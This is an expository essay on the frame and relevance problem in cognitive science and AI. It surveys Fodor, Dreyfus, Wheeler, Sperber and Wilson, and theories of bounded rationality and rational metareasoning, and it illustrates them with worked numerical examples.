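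Step 5 has a more serious weakness, because an agent may have access to everything and consult very little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an internet search for "banana" and "mandolin". The search engine finds the pages that contain both words, among several billion, in a fraction of a second, because it has already indexed which pages contain each word and only has to compare two lists. The search is not encapsulated, since any page could be a result, but it is still tractable. If Fodor's argument rested only on the assumption that a tractable process must be encapsulated, this example would refute it.

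But someone had to type "banana" and "mandolin", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the mystery is how an agent could determine that these, of all things, were relevant to its task. The woman with the wet lawn could look up "wet grass" in her memory and find rain, dew and sprinklers. She would find the roadworks under "pipes" or "yesterday", but she has no reason to look there until she has thought of a burst pipe.

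She might get there by following associations, from grass to water, from water to pipes and from pipes to the road, but she would have to choose the right ones. If each item in memory has links to fifty others, with little overlap, three steps lead to 125,000 items and four steps to over six million. An index makes each step fast but does not determine which steps to take or when to stop, so the agent still faces Hamlet's problem. The designer could add rules that select search terms according to the context, but the program would have to recognise the context, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress.

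### Minds made of modules

Some theorists have defended the option that step 7 rules out, that the whole mind consists of modules, each with a database small enough to search quickly. Fodor replied that something must decide which module gets which problem. If a general-purpose device assigns the problems, part of the mind is not a module, and that part has the original difficulty. If other modules assign them, something must decide which problems go to those modules.

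There may be ways to avoid a central sorter. Deise draws on the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett's comparison of modules with enzymes. An enzyme acts on any molecule that fits it, so a cell needs no dispatcher to send each molecule to the right place. Deise combines this with Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which specialised processes all receive the same broadcast information and respond to it if they can. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers suggests that natural-language sentences could combine the outputs of several modules.

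If proposals like these are right, a mind could be much less encapsulated than any of its parts, so step 7 doesn't hold for the mind as a whole. But these proposals explain familiar cases better than new ones. Enzymes fit their molecules because of a long evolutionary history, and no comparable history connects roadworks to a particular wet lawn. When several modules respond to the same broadcast, the agent also needs a way to choose which response to pursue.

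### A standard no agent could meet

Deise's main objection is to step 1. Fodor held that modular thinking is inherently irrational because it reaches conclusions without considering all the relevant evidence available to the agent. Since Fodor also held that nobody can determine in advance which evidence is relevant, Deise takes him to require that a rational agent consider everything it believes. According to Deise, no finite agent could do this, however fast.

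Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis is true and considers whether one of its beliefs is relevant to it. The agent must answer this second question rationally too, so it must first consider all its evidence about whether the belief is relevant. The same question then arises about each piece of that evidence. If the agent stores its answers as new beliefs, each round gives it more to consider, and it never reaches a conclusion about the original hypothesis. Deise concludes that the standard is wrong, because an agent can't be obliged to do the impossible.

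The regress assumes that an agent must decide whether a belief is relevant before it can take the belief into account, and Fodor could reject that assumption. A mind might let all its beliefs exert some influence without judging which ones matter, much as a kitchen scale responds to everything in the pan. Deise would object that this gives evidence consideration "on the cheap", but Fodor's standard explicitly requires only that the agent attend to the evidence.

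Deise also argues, independently of the regress, that people do not in fact meet the standard. He believes that Manhattan is an island. When he opened a dictionary at random and found the word "grommet", he realised he had never considered whether anything he knew about grommets was relevant to that belief. He thinks one could find a similar omission behind any belief that anyone holds.

Fodor might answer that grommets have nothing to do with Manhattan, so Deise overlooked no relevant evidence. An example from Sperber and Wilson is harder to answer in this way. You are having Granny to dinner and decide to cook osso bucco, a dish of veal shanks, because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You forget that she once said one couldn't find good veal any more. Her remark was relevant and in your memory, yet your decision seems reasonable even though you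 didn't use it. Sperber and Wilson also ask why the standard should stop at memory, when libraries and other people's heads contain relevant evidence too. Similarly, chess novices often fail to foresee consequences that they have all the information to work out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

These examples make it hard to believe that people ever consider everything, and without the standard Fodor cannot dismiss a process just because it leaves evidence out. But people don't leave evidence out at random. Suppose ten of your million beliefs matter to the choice of a dinner and you examine fifty beliefs picked by chance. You would find at least one of the ten in only about one attempt in 2,000. A cook who remembers Granny's favourite restaurant does far better than that. A theory of thinking has to explain how, even if it no longer has to explain how anyone could consider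 everything.

Sperber and Wilson's general theory of relevance offers part of an explanation. Seeing a snake brings to mind what you know about snakes, not what you know about the frame problem. Sperber and Wilson argue that evolution and learning have shaped attention and memory so that what comes to mind easily is more likely to be useful than information picked at random. This is plausible for snakes and for Granny's tastes, where the present is like the past. It does less to explain how someone thinks of a connection for the first time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's general answer to appeals to human limitations is that they do not explain how a mind sets the limits of what it considers.

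### Fridgeons and the choice of vocabulary

Besides the problem of choosing among beliefs, Fodor's 1987 essay raises a difficulty about the terms in which an agent states them. He invented the fridgeon to show that the law of inertia depends on which properties one counts. Something is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if, at that time, it is a particle and his fridge is on. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and when he switches it off, they all stop being fridgeons.

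The claim that most properties stay unchanged can fail even in a small model once properties like being a fridgeon are counted. Suppose there are 1,000 particles with ten ordinary properties each, which makes 10,000 facts, and switching on the fridge changes hardly any of them. Including the property of being a fridgeon adds 1,000 facts, all of which change. Now call any two particles "co-fridgeons" when the fridge is on. This adds one fact for each of the 499,500 pairs, so about 98 per cent of all the facts in the model now change whenever someone switches the fridge on or off.

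None of this is difficult to state in logic. A single successor state axiom is enough: a particle is a fridgeon after an action if the action was switching the fridge on, or if it was a fridgeon already and the action was not switching the fridge off. It need not take much computation either, because a program can store one record of whether the fridge is on and work out the rest when needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the problem as metaphysical. Fodor wants to know what principle excludes fridgeons from the properties to which the law of inertia applies. (Even with ordinary properties the law has large exceptions, since detonating a bomb changes most things about most objects in a room.)

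The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar question about induction in 1954. In a version of his example that uses the year 2100, a thing is "grue" before 2100 if it is green, and from 2100 on if it is blue. Every green emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. If past experience justifies the prediction that emeralds will be green in 2101, it seems to equally support the prediction that they will be grue, which in 2101 means blue.

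Grue is also a problem for the law of inertia. Suppose an emerald is green in 2099 and nothing happens to it. If it stays green, it is green in 2101, but if it stays grue, it is blue in 2101. A program that applied the law to both words would reach two incompatible conclusions, as in the Yale shooting problem, and the law gives no reason to prefer either. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since the same objection could be made to "green". Let "bleen" mean blue before 2100 and green from then on. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before 2100 and bleen from then on.

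Sperber and Wilson reply to Fodor that inferring that a particle is a fridgeon is not worth the effort, because we have no theory of "fridgeonization" and nothing further follows. We do have a theory of refrigeration, so if you learn that some food has been in a fridge, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and those conclusions lead to others.

This is a good explanation of why nobody bothers with fridgeons, but it doesn't settle which vocabulary is right. Sperber and Wilson admit that a concept can be both useless and rich in inferences, and give astrology as an example. They add that cognition mostly does its biological job through theories that are roughly true and give some control over the environment. This requirement excludes astrology but not grue. Until 2100, anyone who infers from a green traffic light that the cars will move could infer the same from a grue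 one and be right just as often, so the difference will appear too late to help us choose between the two concepts.

An agent can act well without solving Goodman's puzzle if it already has a vocabulary that works. People have senses that pick out colours and solid objects, and a robot gets its terms from its designer. But with a poor vocabulary, even a perfect method of selecting facts can fail. Dennett's robot could have saved its battery with a few facts, because one of its terms was "on the wagon". If it could have described only the positions of separate particles, a few facts would not have been enough to infer that the bomb would move with the wagon.

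## Dreyfus and Wheeler on acting without selecting facts

Fodor and most of his critics picture the mind as a large store of beliefs, in which some process has to find the ones that matter. Hubert Dreyfus thought that this picture creates the relevance problem. He thought a skilled agent usually doesn't need to pick out relevant facts, because the situation already prompts a response. A teacher at a blackboard ignores the chalk dust in the corners of the room, and goes to open a window when the room gets too warm. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, says that the windows "solicit us to open them". The teacher also takes for granted, without anything like a frame axiom, that writing "open windows" on the board will not open any.

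### The regress of contexts

Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the hard part was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation. Minsky then proposed frames, which are unrelated to frame axioms. Each frame describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and lists the facts that normally matter there. But a program can use the party frame only once it has recognised that it is at a party. To recognise a party, it needs to know which facts help to identify one, so it needs another frame.

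Dreyfus traced this regress from two dots in a picture in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), in a passage that Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes. It goes roughly like this:

1. To pick out the two dots as eyes, a program must already have recognised that they are in a face.
2. To recognise the face, it must separate relevant features, such as shape and hair, from shadows and highlights.
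3. Those features are relevant only in a broader context, such as a home, where the program can expect to find faces.
4. To recognise the home, it must treat the scene as social and not meteorological, so that it attends to the people and not the clouds. This again depends on a broader context.

Wheeler, also a philosopher, explains why adding rules does not help. The items in the program's store have no significance until something assigns it. A rule that assigns relevance is one more item in the store, so the program needs another rule to determine when the first applies. A shortcut that suits only some situations has the same problem, because the agent must first recognise those situations.

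The regress assumes that a program must settle the context before the details. But a program could weigh them together, since two dots in the right places make a face more likely, and a face makes it more likely that the dots are eyes. Neural networks learn to classify pictures from labelled examples, without separate rules for recognising the context, though they may learn strange categories. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, describes a network that correctly classified pictures of a volcano, some foxes and an ambulance, then labelled them all as mushrooms after changes that a person can barely see. Dreyfus's argument is strong against Minsky's frames, but it does not rule out every way of recognising a context by computation.

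### Starting inside a situation

People do recognise faces and parties, so they must somehow escape the regress. Dreyfus's explanation is that for them it never starts. He drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used the word "thrownness" for the fact that people always find themselves already in a situation where things matter to them. According to Heidegger, we hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon straight away, without first hearing bare sounds and working out what they mean. He thought that hearing a pure noise takes an artificial frame of mind.

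Dreyfus describes tools in the same way. Someone absorbed in leaving a room responds to the chance of going out and may not notice the door as an object. On this view, learning is mainly coming to see finer differences between situations. A city looks different to someone who has learned to find their way around it, so they do not look up facts about it. If a response works badly, the person learns to tell the situation apart from similar ones, and the situation then draws a better response. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty called this loop the "intentional arc".

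Wheeler reconstructs a further argument by Dreyfus about skill. Stored facts are knowledge that something is so, while a skill is knowledge of how to do something. If knowing how cannot be reduced to knowing that, a store of facts cannot explain skills. Even if this is right, it does not rule out computational explanations of skill. A program could keep a bicycle upright by continually adjusting the handlebars in response to sensor readings, without storing any facts about cycling.

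We also can't tell what produces an experience from how it feels. The ear and brain may do a lot of processing before anyone hears a motorcycle. Wheeler agrees with Dreyfus about thrownness but thinks cognitive scientists have no reason to abandon their current theories until someone shows how a machine could have it.

### Robots that consult the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had built machines at MIT that seemed a promising start. Earlier robots constructed an internal model of their surroundings, planned in the model and then acted. Brooks's robots had no central model. They consisted of layers, each connecting sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer might steer away from obstacles while another made the robot wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one. The robot kept checking its sensors instead of maintaining a detailed description of the room, so it could not have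 a false record of where the spoon in the teacup was.

Brooks rejected the traditional kinds of representation, but he allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world". When critics took him to be rejecting all internal representation, he called the criticism invalid. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical survey with the same main title as his own paper, quotes this reply.

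Dreyfus considered the robots an important advance, but said they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". They respond to a few fixed features of the environment that their designer chose, and they do not learn. For example, a robot that turns away from anything solid in its path would turn away from a closed door whether it was patrolling a corridor or trying to escape a fire, although the door matters differently in the two cases.

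He made the same objection to Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented a block by its role at that moment instead of tracking each block as a separate object. When a block in the right role came close, a rule made the program kick it. Agre took the idea of representing objects by their roles from Heidegger, but he also fixed in advance everything that could be relevant in the game.

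Brooks and Dennett later joined a project to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which was supposed to speak, handle objects and protect itself. Dreyfus reports that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had made progress on all of them, but more slowly than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students. The failure gives no support to the hope that adding layers to an insect-like robot will eventually produce human flexibility, though one failed project cannot show that the approach is limited.

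### Relevance within a context and across contexts

Wheeler divides the relevance problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a machine can act appropriately and fluently within a given context. The inter-context problem is how it can adapt to new contexts when nobody can say in advance how many there will be.

For the intra-context problem, Wheeler proposes special-purpose mechanisms that connect an agent directly to the features that matter. His main example is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer to the sound vibrates more strongly, so she can reach the male by moving towards that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, connect the eardrums to the cricket's movements. Their activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the song, so a sound with a different rhythm does not produce the right movements.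 Because the mechanism, in Wheeler's terms, brings its context with it, the cricket does not have to analyse sounds in general and then decide which one is relevant.

Unlike crickets, people learn most of their skills. Wheeler replies that learning could install mechanisms of the same kind. These mechanisms could also contain representations, as in a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built in 1992 to reach a light without hitting anything. The robot's main visual system detects only motion, so it is blind when the robot stands still. Each time the robot moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions of obstacles, without ever working out their shapes or absolute positions. It then takes the clear heading closest to the direction of the light.

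Dreyfus objected that any system with representations must determine which of them are relevant now, and that Wheeler had therefore reintroduced the frame problem. Wheeler seems to be right about the robot, which has nothing to select because it has one current map and one use for it. The difficulty begins when an agent has many representations and many possible uses for each. At that point, a collection of special-purpose mechanisms also needs some way to determine which of them should take over.

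Wheeler accepts that such mechanisms leave the inter-context problem unsolved. He turns to continuous reciprocal causation to address it. In this kind of causation, each part of a system affects and is affected by many others, so its role can change radically over time. His example is the GasNet, a type of artificial neural network. Its units send signals along connections, as in other networks, but can also release a simulated gas that spreads through a region and changes how the units there respond. Signals can trigger the gas, which then alters later signals, so a small network can reorganise itself extensively while it runs. Wheeler suggests that brains may adapt to new contexts in a similar way.

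Wheeler admits that the evidence is "far from decisive". Researchers had used an evolutionary algorithm to design GasNets for simple homing and discrimination tasks, not for an open-ended set of contexts. The explanation is also incomplete, because a network that can reorganise itself could do so in a useless way, as when a person panics and drops what they were doing for something that does not matter. Wheeler says that selection or learning must tune the system "appropriately", but this leaves unanswered his original question of how a system tuned on past contexts responds appropriately to a new one.

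Dreyfus preferred the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded electrical activity in the brains of alert, moving rabbits. Freeman found that a smell produces a pattern across the whole olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smell signals. He modelled these patterns as attractors, states that the activity settles into, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. When a rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for all the others shift slightly. According to Freeman, the pattern for a carrot reflects what carrots have meant to that rabbit and does not stand for the carrot itself. The rabbit is then ready to eat the carrot without inferring that it is food.

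If Freeman is right, experience can change how an animal responds without the animal storing a separate fact. His findings also fit Wheeler's proposal, since brain activity as Freeman describes it is plausibly a case of continuous reciprocal causation. But Dreyfus uses the findings mostly to explain humans, and extending them from a rabbit's sense of smell to a person's sense of what matters is largely conjecture. Dreyfus wrote that time would tell whether Freeman's model was on the right track.

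### Emotions as a guide to what matters

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions deal with the relevance problem by making some features of a situation stand out and temporarily keeping others from consideration. While an emotion lasts, thinking becomes a little like the encapsulated processes of perception. When a red warning light comes on in a cockpit, the pilot immediately feels fear and attends to the aircraft, without first deciding to ignore the view or the time of day.

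According to De Sousa, people learn emotions through "paradigm scenarios", each of which pairs a type of situation with a normal set of responses. Children learn these scenarios from daily life, and stories and art later refine them. Seager adds that evolution first tied emotions to things that mattered for survival, and learning then linked them to more sophisticated signs, such as the pilot's red light.

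Seager thinks this also explains some of our worst mistakes. He tells of a man who cleaned petrol tankers by filling them with water to force out the flammable vapour. The man came back after an hour to check the water level, found it too dark to see, and lit a cigarette lighter. He missed an easy inference. Presumably the dark tank did not frighten him the way a flame near an open can of petrol would have.

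This account covers both successes and failures, but it gives only a rough idea of when to expect each. On this account, people should do well in situations that resemble scenarios they have learned. But the agent still has to recognise which scenario it is in, and fear can fix attention on the wrong thing. Seager himself calls it a "big assumption" that emotions point to what is really relevant, and says that nobody can yet give the neurological details.

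### Relevance and the whole agent

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, argues that it is a mistake to look for relevance in an agent's computations alone. She compares relevance to the way an animal keeps its temperature steady. Several mechanisms contribute, and if one fails, another usually makes up for it. Temperature regulation depends on how all the mechanisms work together in a particular body and environment, so it can't be identified with any one of them.

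Miracchi's main example is the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you do not arrive empty-handed. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, and you may bring wine, flowers or a toy for your colleague's child. In a different situation, the same words could be a request for advice on how to invite someone else, and the bottle in your bag could be one you plan to keep. Miracchi concludes that no fixed relation between physical inputs and movements captures the rule. She asks instead how computation, body and surroundings can together produce an agent that responds to what things mean.

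Miracchi describes an agent's mechanisms in one model and its intelligent behaviour in another, then investigates how changes to the mechanisms alter the behaviour. She and two colleagues applied this method to six examples from research on legged robots. They described how simple abilities can combine so that a robot exploits opportunities in its surroundings, such as a surface it can walk on, without explicitly representing them. The method is more a way of studying the problem than an answer to it, and Miracchi accepts that there may be no general theory, only explanations of particular behaviours in an agent's usual surroundings.

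Dreyfus also concluded that a program would need a detailed model of a human body, with its needs, pleasures and cultural background, before things could matter to it as they do to us, and he thought that nobody would ever build one. Language models have since made it harder to hold that a program needs a body to respond to relevance, since they have no bodies but recognise a dinner invitation in almost any wording and can suggest what to bring. Dreyfus's defenders could answer that these programs learned from text by people who do have bodies, and that nothing matters to the programs themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the programs cannot find what is relevant.

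### Changing context, planning ahead and noticing the unusual

Dreyfus's position explains fluent action in familiar settings well, but he agreed that the problem "reasserts itself when we need to change contexts". He replied that other situations are already at the edge of our attention. Someone who faces the front of a house already feels drawn to walk round and see the back. In the same way, situations that were relevant before can draw us away from what we are doing. He suggested that the brain is open to this because, on Freeman's account, a rabbit's whole set of attractors collapses and forms again with every sniff. This could explain why a teacher responds to a fire alarm during a lesson, since alarms have interrupted lessons before, but it does not explain how the woman connected her wet lawn with roadworks for the first time.

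Dreyfus gave a similar example about betting on horses. Bettors usually consider the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Occasionally the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. An experienced bettor who comes across such a fact can see that it matters, and Dreyfus admitted that this ability "seems magical". He thought the mystery disappears once we see that learning changes the brain so that we experience relevance directly. In a 2008 version of his essay, he added that our familiarity with the world lets us "step back and figure out what is relevant and how". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he does not explain how we do this, and the objection seems right. His example is also easier than Fodor's problem, because the bettor has already come across the fact, whereas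 the woman had to think of the roadworks herself.

Planning is difficult for a different reason. When someone packs for a trip to a rainy country, nothing in a dry bedroom prompts them to pack a raincoat. Dreyfus and Wheeler both accept that people use representations for some problems, especially when fluent activity breaks down, but they add that the interrupted activity still limits what the person considers. A driver with a puncture sees a damaged part of the car, not a lump of rubber with a certain mass, and so is already thinking about repairs. This is a good reply for problems that interrupt an activity, but a traveller planning a journey months ahead has no interrupted activity to narrow the options. If any use of representations brings the relevance problem with it, as Dreyfus argued against Wheeler, the problem returns whenever a person stops to plan.

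## The cost of thinking and rules for when to stop

A traveller planning a journey months ahead has to think about weather, trains and money while sitting in a room that contains none of them. If thinking took no time or memory, the traveller could consider everything they know and would never have to work out what is relevant. For real agents, each step of reasoning uses both. Several theories of rationality take this into account, and they give at least a partial answer to Fodor's question of when to stop thinking.

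### Why an agent cannot reason with everything it knows

Suppose an agent is unsure whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran and whether the lawn is wet. There are eight possible combinations, and the agent needs a probability for each. A table of these probabilities is called a joint distribution. Because the eight probabilities must add up to 1, any seven determine the last. Without assumptions about how the variables are related, a joint distribution over n true-or-false variables needs 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 numbers, which is over a billion for thirty variables.

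A causal network needs far fewer numbers. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, and each variable has a small table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes' values. If none of thirty variables has more than three direct causes, no table needs more than eight numbers, so the whole network needs at most 240.

The agent still has to draw conclusions from these numbers, such as how likely a burst pipe is, given that the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference of this kind is NP-hard. NP problems are those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Sudoku is an example, since checking a completed puzzle takes seconds but solving one can take much longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every NP problem, so a fast general method for solving it would provide a fast method for them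 all. "Fast" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*), but the question was still open in late November 2026.

Cooper's result is about the worst case. Programs can work through some networks quickly, such as those in which no two variables are connected by more than one path. An agent might also accept a rough answer, but Davis points out in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that for many common problems, even approximating the answer to a fixed accuracy is intractable in general. Sometimes an agent does not need to calculate probabilities. According to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, there are probably distributions from which a program can quickly draw random examples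 even though it cannot efficiently compute the probabilities.

All this assumes the agent already has the right network. An agent that has to find out which variables cause which must choose among 25 possible networks for three variables and about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> for ten. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, concluded that perfect rationality was a poor foundation for AI because no agent could meet its requirements. They proposed bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, though it may be very hard to find.

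### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed a simpler response, which he called satisficing. An agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it, instead of looking for the best one. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second gamble's payoffs are all between $5.50 and $9.75, so this person may take it without looking at the other five.

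The result depends on the aspiration level, and in simple cases one can calculate the best level. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and examining another offer costs 0.2. If the agent already has an offer worth a, examining one more will gain it (10 − a)<sup>2</sup>/20 on average. This equals 0.2 when a is 8, so the agent should take the first offer worth 8 or more. If examining an offer costs 0.8, the best level falls to 6. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable level is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly. But to calculate the best level, the agent must know what sort of offers to expect.

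The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed Simon's idea into a collection of "fast and frugal" heuristics, rules of thumb that use very little information. One of them, Take the Best, can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. It starts with the clue that has been the most reliable in the past, perhaps whether a city is the national capital. If only one city is a capital, it picks that one and ignores everything else. Otherwise, it goes on to the next clue. Davis notes that simple heuristics can sometimes beat approximate probabilistic inference that uses the same limited resources.

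Some philosophers, including Carruthers, have suggested that rules like these explain how thinking in general stays tractable. Chow (2011), in *Heuristics, Concepts, and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that most of them suit a narrow kind of task, in which someone who knows little about the alternatives chooses between two options or estimates a quantity. People usually have more than two options and know them well, as when they decide what to cook. Take the Best also needs a list of clues ranked by reliability before it can start, and nobody trying to explain a wet lawn has such a list with roadworks on it.

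### Counting thought as a cost

Resource-rational analysis, as Lieder and Griffiths present it, treats the choice of a way of thinking as a problem with a best solution. Of all the procedures that a particular brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation

The cost of a thinking procedure depends on how long it takes, how much mental capacity it occupies and how useful that capacity would be for something else. Lieder and Griffiths contrast this with an older economic theory that included only the cost of gathering information, such as the time a shopper spends visiting different shops. Their theory also includes mental effort, which is greater when the shopper imagines every situation in which they might use a product than when they just compare prices.

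Dennett's robots show how the two terms work together. Pulling the wagon out had an expected utility of −996.7 and carrying the battery had one of 45. Suppose that checking what else is on the wagon costs 5 and that checking every consequence costs 500:

| Procedure | Expected utility of the action it leads to | Cost of thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −996.7 | 0 | −996.7 |
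| Check what else is on the wagon | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Check every consequence | 45 | 500 | −455 |

The second procedure is the best. But an agent that drew up this table before acting would have to work through all three procedures, including the one that required too much computation. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this difficulty by leaving the choice of procedure to evolution, childhood development and learning. They think these processes have usually found a good procedure already, often a simple rule, and the person only has to use it. They also accept that nobody can have a separate rule for every situation, and that a mind may need further heuristics for choosing its heuristics.

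The approach can also help explain how an agent chooses what to think about. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix, in which an agent chooses among thousands of variables that could affect a decision. The agent favours variables that change a lot, make a large difference to the options and need little attention. It assumes a default value for each of the others, much as a sensible robot would assume that a room contains no elephants. This is close to what Dennett's robots needed. But the agent must have a rough idea of how much each variable matters, and forming that idea also takes some of its limited resources.

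The evidence that people think in a resource-rational way is mixed. Gabaix's model predicted people's choices better than standard expected utility theory did. In other experiments, people judged whether more dots were moving left or right, and they could earn the most by finding the right balance between speed and accuracy. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen found that people waited for too much information before answering, whereas psychologists have often concluded that people decide too quickly.

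Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the theory mainly as a method for generating models of the mind. When a model's predictions are wrong, the researcher can revise its assumptions about people's cognitive limits and the time or effort thinking takes, then test it again. This is reasonable if other evidence supports the new assumptions. Otherwise almost any behaviour could be called optimal, since the researcher can always suppose that a thought the person didn't have would have taken too much time or effort. Davis objects that such models usually fix how a person represents a problem and are then used to find the best way to solve it, which leaves out how the person came to represent it that way.

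The approach has nonetheless spread beyond psychology. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) built a class of economic models that can include how an agent forms its memories and make its cognitive limits part of the decision problem.

### What one more thought is worth

When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it evaluated 200 million positions a second and he evaluated perhaps three. Kasparov could have kept the match close only by choosing very well which positions to think about. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of such choices, in which an agent treats each possible computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good arrived at it independently.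 Good wanted to use it to control a chess program's search.

The benefit of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision. Suppose an agent has one option worth 6 and another that has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 9 and is otherwise worth 4. The second option is worth 5 on average, so an agent that has to choose now should take the first. If the agent can first find out what the second option is worth, it has a 20 per cent chance of learning that the answer is 9, switching and gaining 3. Otherwise it keeps its first choice and gains nothing. Finding out is therefore worth 0.2 × (9 − 6) = 0.6 on average. If finding out reduces the final value by 0.3, the agent should think, and will end up with 6.3 on average. If it reduces the final value by 0.7, the agent should take the 6 without thinking further, because thinking would leave it with 5.9 on average.

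*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, says computation is pointless when it uses resources worth more than what it gains, or when it cannot make a difference. If the rival option could be worth at most 5.9, the agent would gain nothing by finding out its value, however unsure the agent was. R1D1's proof about the colour of the walls was a waste for the same reason, since no result would have changed the robot's plan.

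Whether learning more about one option can change an agent's choice depends on the other options, including those whose value it already knows. Hay and colleagues describe a choice among three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent knows exactly what the third is worth. If the third is worth 0, the agent will choose the second, which is worth 1 on average. Learning the second option's value can't by itself change this choice, because even 0.25 is more than either of the others is worth on average. Learning the first option's value is worth 0.25, because half the time it will exceed the second's average by 0.5. If the third option is instead worth 1, the agent can switch to it when the second turns out to be worth only 0.25, and gain 0.75. Learning the second option's value is then worth 0.375, more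 than learning the first's. So an agent can't rely on a fixed ranking of which questions matter most.

Valuing a whole line of thought is much harder, because the value of each step depends on which steps the agent would take afterwards. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by treating every step as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues point out that this tends to make an agent stop too early. For example, suppose the current choice is worth 6, and the rival is worth 9 if two independent facts both hold, each with a probability of 0.3, and 4 otherwise. Learning that one fact holds raises the rival's expected value to only 5.5, which is still less than 6, so the first step seems worthless. But both facts hold 9 per cent of the time, which makes the two steps together worth 0.09 × 3 = 0.27. If each check reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, and the agent makes the second only when the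 first succeeds, the average reduction is 0.13. The search is therefore worth making, but an agent following the one-step rule never starts it. Testing facts one at a time failed in the same way in Gryz's example of the frozen bomb.

Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule never continues thinking when the best possible rule would stop, though it may stop too early. They also proved that the best rule takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the first example, perfect information is worth 0.6, so if each step cost 0.1, the average could not exceed six steps. The agent might reasonably take more on a particular occasion, because the evidence can stay balanced and the time already spent is no reason to stop.

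This answers Hamlet's problem in some settings. Rules that Hay and colleagues built on these ideas did better than a popular alternative at choosing which moves to simulate in the board game Go. Go suits the method because its rules determine every legal move, and a program can learn from experience how much a simulation is likely to reveal. The woman with the wet lawn has no such list of possibilities, so although thinking about a burst pipe might be very valuable to her, she can weigh that value against the time and effort it takes only if the possibility has already occurred to her.

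### Relevance as effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson developed their theory of relevance mainly to explain how people understand one another, and it does not require anyone to calculate values in advance. They define the relevance of a piece of information to a person at a given time by its cognitive effect, which is the forming or revising of beliefs, and the effort of processing it. Other things being equal, information is more relevant the greater its effect and the less effort it takes.

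They illustrate this with a lottery that has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. Suppose you hold a ticket and someone tells you one of the following:

- (a) Your prize is $500.
- (b) Your ticket has won one of the three prizes.
- (c) Exactly one of these two statements is true: you did not win $500; 49 is not the square root of 2207.

(a) is more relevant than (b) because it tells you everything (b) does and more, with no extra effort. It is also more relevant than (c), which leads to exactly the same conclusion but takes more effort to work out. The square root of 2207 is about 46.98, so the second statement in (c) is true, the first must be false, and you have won $500.

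This notion of benefit is broader than Russell and Wefald's, for whom a computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. News that leads you to revise many beliefs about ancient Rome has a large cognitive effect even if you never act on it. The broader notion seems right for curiosity and conversation. It is less useful to a robot trying to save its battery from a bomb, because the robot could learn a great deal about the wagon's wheels and still fail to save the battery.

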